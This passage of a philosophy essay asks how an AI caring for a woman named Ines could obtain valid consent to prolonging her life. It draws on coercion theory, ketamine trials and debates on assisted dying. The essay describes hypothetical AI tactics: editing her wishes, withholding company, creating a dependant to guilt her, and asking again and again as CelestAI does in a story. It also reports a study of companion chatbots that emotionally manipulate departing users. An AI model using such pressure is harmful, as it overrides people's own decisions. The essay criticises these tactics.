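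In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson argue that a biomedical intervention that restricts someone's freedom to act wrongly would most plausibly preserve their autonomy if it met two conditions: the person chooses it autonomously, and it works by weakening a desire that restricts their autonomy. They are writing about moral enhancement, but the conditions also make sense for a wish to die. Treatment can meet both if Ines accepts the drug and the wish comes from her depression. Edit meets neither if she never asked for it and had reached her decision with a clear head.

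Gorin discusses an intermediate case in which a doctor chooses her words to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits the patient's own considered judgments. He thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong, because the patient isn't responsive enough to reasons and has good reason, from her own point of view, to decide that way. This reasoning wouldn't excuse Edit, because Ines was responding well to her solitude.

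Existing drugs can relieve suicidal thoughts quickly. Abbar, Demattei and colleagues (2022), in *Ketamine for the acute treatment of severe suicidal ideation*, report a trial with 156 adults in France who had voluntarily entered hospital because of such thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned 73 to two infusions of ketamine, an anaesthetic, and 83 to two infusions of a salt-water placebo, in addition to usual care. On the third day, 63 per cent of the ketamine group were in full remission, with few or no suicidal thoughts left, compared with 32 per cent of the placebo group. Two hours after the first infusion, the rates were already 44 and 7 per cent, according to *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine*, a 2025 review.

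The benefit depended on the diagnosis. Among patients with bipolar disorder, 85 per cent were in remission on the third day with ketamine and 28 per cent with placebo. Among those with depression, which Ines has in Treatment, the figures were 42 and 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. After six weeks, about 70 per cent of the whole ketamine group and 56 per cent of the placebo group were in remission, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Psychedelics*, another 2025 review, discusses the trial's claim of "persistent benefits" in a section on misleading reporting.

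EBSCO, which publishes summaries of medical evidence, points out that patients may have been able to tell from how they felt whether they had received ketamine. Other trials reduce this problem by giving the comparison group midazolam, a sedative with noticeable effects of its own. *Comparative Efficacy and Safety of Ketamine Versus Midazolam for Suicidality* (Shah, Sawaira and colleagues, 2026) combined ten such trials with 649 participants. Ketamine reduced suicidal thoughts more than midazolam did on both scales, but no trial followed people for longer than two weeks. When Shah and colleagues left out a single study, the difference on one scale shrank from 4.3 points to 2.4 and was no longer significant, although they describe the result as unaffected.

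The evidence may improve with a planned trial of ketamine in 100 acutely suicidal people, whatever their diagnosis, described in *The Ketamine Trial for Acute Suicidality (KETA)* (Strous, Roelandt and colleagues, 2025). The same group has also published a warning, *Ketamine addiction following a single sub-anaesthetic ketamine treatment for acute suicidality* (Roelandt, Strous and colleagues, 2026), about a 25-year-old woman whose suicidal thoughts eased briefly after one dose in a pilot study. She then sought ketamine illegally to get the calming effect back, became addicted, and attempted suicide when she lost access to it. One case can't show how common this is.

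Ketamine probably reduces suicidal thoughts for some days in many people, but the trials didn't test whether patients became better at responding to reasons. The analysis by Abbar and colleagues suggests that ketamine worked partly by easing mental pain. For patients who wanted to die because of that pain, the drug may have removed the reason, as a painkiller would. For others, the pain may have been a response to something in their lives, and the drug may have dulled the response while leaving the cause in place. The trial's results fit either description. Ordinary help may also have contributed, since nearly a third of the placebo group were in remission within three days, and usual care included regular meetings with staff, psychotherapy and family meetings.

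### Telling restoration from installation

If a drug removes a wish to die, that does not show that the wish was a symptom. The implant in Edit would remove the wish whatever had caused it. The 2025 review of lithium, ketamine and clozapine describes a study in which ketamine reduced suicidal thoughts in people who had recently learned they had cancer. Some of them may also have been mentally ill, but others were presumably responding to very bad news.

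The wish to die also cannot by itself prove that someone has stopped responding to reasons. If it did, nobody could want to die with a clear head, and every edit would count as a cure. Evidence of an impairment has to come from elsewhere in the person's life. Ines in Treatment no longer enjoys music or food, and good news about people she loves doesn't move her. Ines in Edit is miserable alone but cheers up when somebody visits. Anyone could notice this difference without judging whether either of them should live.

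The effects of the intervention are also evidence. If a drug restores Ines's responsiveness, she should respond better to many things, bad as well as good. She should enjoy good company, be bored by dull company and be upset when a friend is ill. If everything now delights her, the drug has replaced one kind of unresponsiveness with another. An intervention that changes only her attitude to dying, in the direction the AI needs, is probably an installation.

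These checks don't settle which reasons she ought to respond to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this as a problem for theories that define manipulation as interference with someone's response to reasons, because philosophers recognise many kinds of reason. If she ought to respond to whatever reasons there really are, an AI convinced that life is always worth living will conclude that everyone who disagrees is responding wrongly. But if the reasons depend on a person's present values, someone who values nothing because she is depressed may seem to be responding correctly when she asks to die.

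For most people, a better standard is what moved them before they became ill. Ines used to love music, so we can tell that she has lost something. If she instead regarded her life as complete but still enjoyed her friends and her garden, this standard would find nothing to restore, even though none of it made her want another century. The standard helps less with someone who has wanted to die for as long as she can remember, because she has no earlier outlook for comparison. A doctor could offer her a treatment as an experiment she can stop, then pause it and ask her which state she prefers.

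It would also help to define success before treatment begins, and not to count the renewal as part of it. In the French trial, treatment counted as a success if the patient's suicidal thoughts went away, which makes sense for a hospital trying to keep people alive through a crisis. If an AI that needs Ines's consent used the same measure, it would treat every refusal as a sign that the treatment hasn't worked yet. Suppose the drug lifts her depression and she enjoys music again, but she then considers a hundred years alone and declines the renewal. The treatment has still succeeded. If the AI then raises the dose until she says yes, it is using the drug as it would use the implant.

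## Improvements that put pressure on the person

The AI could press Ines in ways other than raising the dose until she agrees. Suppose it finds the people she would like best and keeps them away until she accepts the renewal. It hasn't touched her brain or lied to her, and company would be a real reason for her to live. But if she says yes, the AI has got her consent by prolonging her loneliness.

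Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, divide manipulation into three kinds: manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. The lie about the neighbour who longs to see Ines manipulates her information, and the scent in Ambient manipulates her psychologically. Someone who manipulates her options changes what she can choose between, so she may understand her situation perfectly and still be under pressure.

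This is a very broad category. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, points out that it would include a professor who offers students extra credit for attending a lecture. For Faden and Beauchamp, whether such influence undermines autonomy depends on how hard the person finds it to resist and how far it interferes with her understanding. Ines understands the AI's terms, so the only question left is how hard they are to resist, and she might find a wonderful group of friends harder to resist than a mild threat. Blumenthal-Barby would also ask whether the influence blocks or burdens the person's options, and what the influencer owes her, given their relationship. These questions are more useful here because they address what the AI was entitled to do.

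### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) still shapes the debate about when a proposal puts illegitimate pressure on someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held, roughly, that one person coerces another when he credibly announces that he will make an action less attractive to her and she refrains from it partly to avoid what he announced. But ordinary offers have the same form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The robber's proposal is a threat because refusing it would leave the victim worse off than some baseline.

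Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day promises to spare him if he performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and "threat" is clearly the better description. When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

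The baseline a person prefers can also be the usual arrangement rather than the morally required one. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts Nozick's case of a supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands that he perform a disagreeable task as well. Morally, the supplier should sell him nothing, so by that standard the new proposal is an offer. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, and Nozick suggests that the new demand is therefore a threat.

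Suppose Ines would have about ten years left if she declined the renewal, and the AI tells her she will have company only if she accepts. Whether this is a threat depends on how she has been living and on what the AI owes her.

| Ines's life until now | The AI owes her company | The AI doesn't owe her company |
|---|---|---|
| She has been alone for years | Offer by the usual baseline, threat by the moral one | Offer by both |
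| The AI has been bringing her friends | Threat by both | Threat by the usual baseline, offer by the moral one |

When the baselines disagree, Ines prefers the one that includes company, so the proposal is a threat under Nozick's rule. It is an offer only if she has been alone and the AI doesn't owe her company.

Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is the starting point for much later work, uses only the moral baseline. He also requires that the person have no reasonable choice but to give in. On his view, if an AI owed Ines nothing, its threat to send her friends away would count as an offer. Even if it did owe her company, the threat would be coercive only if ten lonely years were bad enough to leave her no reasonable alternative to accepting.

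The usual baseline works poorly when one party controls everything, because that party also controls what is usual. The AI could leave Ines alone for a decade, and company would then count as an offer. Harry Frankfurt suggested comparing a proposal with what would happen without the proposer's contribution. *Coercion*, a 2026 lecture handout, calls this the "subtraction baseline". But without the AI that runs her home and brings her food, Ines would have almost nothing, so nearly anything it proposed would look generous.

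David Zimmerman's baseline deals with this better. He asks what the person would have if the proposer weren't keeping her from something better. If an employer offers a destitute man on an island a pittance for his work, and has also prevented anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive. Likewise, if the AI controls Ines's transport and messages and uses them to stop her meeting people on her own, its offer of company is coercive even if it never owed her any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the islander is really coerced by whatever keeps him on the island, and that the dispute over whether to call the offer itself coercive may be mostly verbal. Either way, the AI shouldn't be able to rely on Ines's agreement.

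If the AI merely fails to help Ines, without blocking anything, we have to ask what it owes her. Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects to accounts that define coercion by people's rights, because we must then settle who has a right to what before we can say whether anyone is being coerced. In Ines's case, though, the moral question doesn't seem very hard. Introducing her to people takes the AI almost no effort, and she has few other ways of meeting anyone. If a nursing home allowed visitors only to residents who agreed to an operation, nobody would accept the excuse that the home was offering them a benefit.

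The AI may still tell Ines what declining would mean. A companion handout on Nozick, *Coercion* (2026), explains his distinction between threats and warnings with the example of a teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail. The teacher wants to change the student's behaviour, but this is a warning because the teacher would fail him anyway and isn't failing him to make laziness less attractive. Similarly, the AI can truthfully tell Ines that her friends will miss her if she dies. That would be harder to defend as a warning if the AI had chosen friends for her who couldn't bear to lose her.

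### Creating someone who needs Ines

In the Dependant case, the AI does something close to that. It creates a person, Theo, who loves Ines and would be bereft without her. The AI never tells Ines what will happen if she refuses, because she can see that for herself.

The earlier scoring of Ines's reasons put her lonely life at −3 and death at 0. Improving her life raises its score to +6 and leaves death at 0. Suppose instead that Theo's company gives her no pleasure, but the thought of abandoning him counts 6 against dying. Her life still scores −3, while death now scores −6, so she agrees to live. The AI has only made death worse for her, and the life she accepts is no better in her eyes than the one she turned down.

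A threat also works by making an alternative worse, but the AI hasn't made Ines any proposal. The second handout discusses Nozick's brief treatment of such cases, in which somebody arranges for an action to have bad consequences without threatening anyone. The handout suggests that if he did this to prevent the action, the other person could reasonably complain that he forced her not to act.

Theo would probably be good company as well. If he relieved Ines's solitude, her life would rise to +2, and she might accept the renewal even if he could manage well without her. To find out, an independent person could ask what she would decide if Theo were certain to be happy after her death. If she would still want to live, he has improved her life, but if she would decline with relief, she is staying only because she can't bring herself to hurt him.

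The friends in Improvement would grieve too, and nobody accuses people who befriend a suicidal neighbour of cornering her. Someone might even give a grieving widower a dog partly so that he has to get up in the morning. But the widower can refuse the dog or give it to another family, and it will probably be happy there. Only Ines can meet Theo's need, because the AI made him that way. The AI also relies on Theo's grief to get Ines's consent, whereas the friends' grief is a side effect of their friendship.

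This is a problem for the view that consent is valid as long as it responds to reasons. Ines's decision does respond to reasons, since she would reconsider if Theo came to love somebody else. *Moral and Intellectual Gymnastics in Defense of Canada's Out-of-Control MAiD Regime* (Pullman, 2023) describes a more brutal case. A criminal holds a parent and child hostage and will release one of them only if the parent kills either the child or himself. If the parent does neither, both will die. The parent decides to die for the child. He has an excellent reason and understands his situation, but his decision doesn't give the criminal permission to do anything. Ines's situation is far less cruel, and she stays alive for somebody's sake rather than dying for it, but in both cases another party uses a person's love to settle that person's decision about whether to live or die.

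Someone could reply that people often make decisions like this. A mother who would otherwise refuse surgery may agree to donate a kidney because her son needs one. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that some scholars think moral pressure on relatives to donate organs can be coercive. But if that pressure always invalidated consent, hardly any devoted parent could validly consent. A surgeon who didn't help create the pressure can accept the mother's consent, just as the tattooist could accept his customer's. But if the surgeon had damaged the son's kidneys to get one of hers, her consent wouldn't entitle him to operate. The AI resembles the surgeon who caused the damage, because it created the need that Ines is responding to.

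Kiener also discusses Joel Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg considers this offer coercive even though the millionaire didn't cause the illness. Unlike the millionaire, the AI created Theo's need, which counts against it, but it isn't offering to help him in return for Ines's consent. Ines also has no general right that nobody should need her, since parents grow old and come to depend on children who never agreed to it. Her complaint is that the AI gave her this responsibility to control a decision that was hers. If that wrongs her, as it seems to, the AI can't rely on the consent it obtained this way.

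Theo also has a complaint, but it is harder to state. He can't say that he would have been better off if the AI had acted differently, because he wouldn't have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. His life may also be a good one. But the AI made his happiness depend on a single person who wanted to die, and left him to grieve if she refused to go on living. A decent parent would want a child to be able to survive such a loss, but the AI had a reason to want the opposite, because the worse his grief would be, the more likely Ines was to agree.

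So the AI seems to wrong both of them. If Ines had known the whole plan beforehand and asked the AI to create someone for her to live for, she would have much less to complain about, but Theo would be just as vulnerable. Without such a request, the best remedy would be to help Theo form other attachments and then ask Ines again. Editing his love for her would be quicker, but he might have as strong an objection to that as she has to the removal of her wish to die.

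### CelestAI and the companion apps

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a story by Iceman, imagines an AI that changes people's options on a much larger scale. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of fiction, a company builds CelestAI to run an online game based on *My Little Pony* and gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", with their consent. CelestAI comes to want people to upload, which means moving their minds permanently into the game. Each person must agree, but according to TV Tropes, CelestAI knows enough psychology and has enough influence over the world to arrange events so that almost anyone will. As more people leave, those who remain watch civilisation slowly collapse around them.

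In the story, CelestAI denies that this is coercion, on the grounds that people's own choices lead them to agree. It may be right about someone who uploads late if we use the usual baseline, since an empty city is normal by then. Zimmerman's baseline fits better because it is the life that person would have had if CelestAI hadn't helped to empty the city. Ines's AI could do the same on a small scale by finding her last few acquaintances attractive homes far away.

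CelestAI also keeps asking, no matter how many times a person refuses. According to TV Tropes, a yes spoken in anger or frustration counts as consent. Because a single yes is enough, a person who wants to stay out has to refuse every time.

Some chatbots already put pressure on people who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies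 implied that the user's departure would hurt the companion, and 13 per cent described physically restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. It was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. One app can't establish that the business model explains the difference, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

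To measure the effect of these tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. When the companion replied with a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 more seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said that it existed only for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. The most effective reply was a hint that it had one more thing to say, after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

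Part of this gap probably arises because people normally feel they should answer a hint but not a plain goodbye. The researchers' analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger at the chatbot. They weren't enjoying themselves more, and guilt didn't explain why they stayed. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

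None of this comes close to reversing a settled decision about whether to live. A stranger's plea after a quarter of an hour is also weaker than what Theo could say to Ines after a year, and Theo's plea would be true. A result from another experiment applies better to their case. In it, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined being the user, and rated how inclined they would be to give up the app. The needy plea scored 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. The hint scored 43, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. So people hardly minded the tactic that held people longest, and a lack of complaints from Ines would be poor evidence that the AI wasn't pressing her.

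### Choosing to die in unjust conditions

If bad circumstances can corrupt a decision to live, they might also corrupt a decision to die. Canadian ethicists have argued about this since the country opened assisted dying to people with chronic conditions who aren't near death. Some applicants, like Amir Farsoud, give poverty or housing as a main reason. In *Hoping for MAiD*, Ishikura (2026) reports that a United Nations committee on disability rights has expressed concern that disabled Canadians are seeking death because of social conditions the state should address.

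Wiebe and Mullin (2023), in *Decision-making in injustice*, argue that it is a mistake to question the autonomy of people in unjust circumstances who ask for help to die, even to protect them. The people they describe have looked for other ways to relieve their suffering and found none. Wiebe and Mullin think assessors should treat such a request like any other, by checking that the person is competent and the choice informed. They argue that injustice calls for social reform, and that denying the request would take away one of the person's options while leaving the injustice in place.

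Pullman offers his hostage story as a parody of this reasoning, since the parent also makes an informed choice among the options available. But the story seems to count more against the criminal's conduct than against Wiebe and Mullin's argument. The parent may well have chosen autonomously, and taking away his chance to save his child would not help him. We object to the person who set the terms and then acts on the choice. A doctor who has no power over rents differs from the hostage-taker. A government that leaves someone without housing and also provides the assisted death is somewhere between the two.

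Other writers have also moved the argument away from autonomy. Christie and Li (2024), in *Medically assisted dying in Canada and unjust social conditions*, agree that people in unjust conditions can be autonomous. Their ethical concern is that some people may ask to die mainly because of those conditions rather than illness or disability. Ishikura defends the applicants' autonomy by arguing that people exercise it through a certain kind of hope, which they can have even under injustice. Kious, in *Hard choices*, argues that injustice doesn't always invalidate a choice to die, and that what matters is whether anyone can remedy the injustice.

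Kious's question applies directly to Ines. A Canadian doctor can't build a patient a flat, but the AI could end Ines's solitude within weeks. If it left her alone and then helped her die at her request, it could truthfully say that she was competent and well informed, but it would still have let her die of something it could easily have fixed. An AI with the opposite aim, which wanted to save the cost of her upkeep, could get a sincere request to die simply by neglecting her.

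This doesn't give the AI a reason to override her refusal. Wiebe and Mullin are right that taking away a person's choice is a bad way to make up for the conditions in which she made it. The AI should offer her company at once and leave the decision open for as long as is medically possible. If she declines the company too, there is little reason left to blame her refusal on neglect.

### The burden of having to choose

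Even someone with good options can be worse off for having to choose between them. Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, uses this point to argue against giving patients a formal right to euthanasia. He believes that death is sometimes a benefit and that a person can be morally entitled to help in dying. But he thinks having the option would harm some patients even if, as he assumes for the sake of argument, they never choose wrongly.

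One of his examples, borrowed from Gerald Dworkin, is a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the safe. If he can open it, robbers have a reason to point a gun at him, and opening it will then be his best choice. Another example is a person invited to a dinner, who can now stay away only by refusing, when before she could have been absent without doing anything. She may sensibly accept and still wish nobody had asked her.

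Velleman thinks that the option of euthanasia stops people from staying alive by default. Others normally take a person's existence as a given, but once she has the option to die, they may see her survival as her choice and expect her to justify it. A frail patient who senses that her family is tired may then find that she has no answer they would accept, and dying may really have become the better choice for her. *'Alive by default'* (2019), which examines the argument critically, describes the burden as having to justify one's continued existence to others to seem reasonable.

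The weight of this burden depends on the people around the patient, many of whom would never ask for a justification. Withholding the option also harms those who need it. Velleman says he hasn't reached a final view on the policy, and suggests the law might permit doctors to perform euthanasia with the patient's consent without giving patients a right to it.

The rule that protects Ines also burdens her, because she may have to justify whichever choice she makes. Each time a renewal falls due, she must either accept it and go on living or decline it and die, so nobody in her position can simply grow old. If she accepts, someone who resents the resources she uses may ask what she is living for. If she declines, someone who loves her may ask how she could leave, and Theo makes that question almost impossible to answer. Even Improvement has a drawback for her, since spending an evening alone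 now means turning her neighbours down.

Abolishing the choice would be worse, because the AI would then decide for Ines. The AI also can't solve the problem by asking whether she wants to be asked. Velleman points out that this often creates the same awkwardness, like asking someone whether she would like an invitation. But the AI can control how often the question comes up. Ines could give consent that lasts until she withdraws it, so she wouldn't have to defend her existence at every renewal. She could also say no and have the AI treat the matter as closed.

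### Separating the help from the answer

The most direct protection against pressure is to make the improvements unconditional. If Ines will have her friends and her work for the rest of her life whatever she decides, the AI isn't threatening her by either of Nozick's baselines. By refusing, she loses only the years of life she is turning down. She has to be told this before she answers, and be able to believe it. Kiener notes that prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything their guards ask, even without a threat, because the guards control so much of their lives. An AI that runs Ines's home could have the same effect on her without meaning to. It would help if somebody else controlled her visits, or could at least stop the AI from cutting them off.

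Ines also needs a right to refuse that holds up against repeated asking. CelestAI's victims can say no as often as they like, but no number of refusals ends the asking. A better rule would let Ines end the discussion for a fixed period but reopen it whenever she wants. A yes given in anger or exhaustion shouldn't count until she has repeated it on a calmer day to someone with no stake in the answer. She should also be able to refuse the improvements, since visitors she can't turn away put pressure on her, however kind they are.

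The AI needs a separate rule about dependants, because Theo's grief would put pressure on Ines to stay even if the AI promised her everything unconditionally. The AI shouldn't create anyone to give her a reason to stay. When it introduces her to people, it should prefer those who have other friends, which will sometimes mean passing over the person most likely to change her mind.

These rules would make it harder for the AI to get Ines's consent. Some people in her position would accept the friends and the work, enjoy them for ten years, and still decline the renewal.
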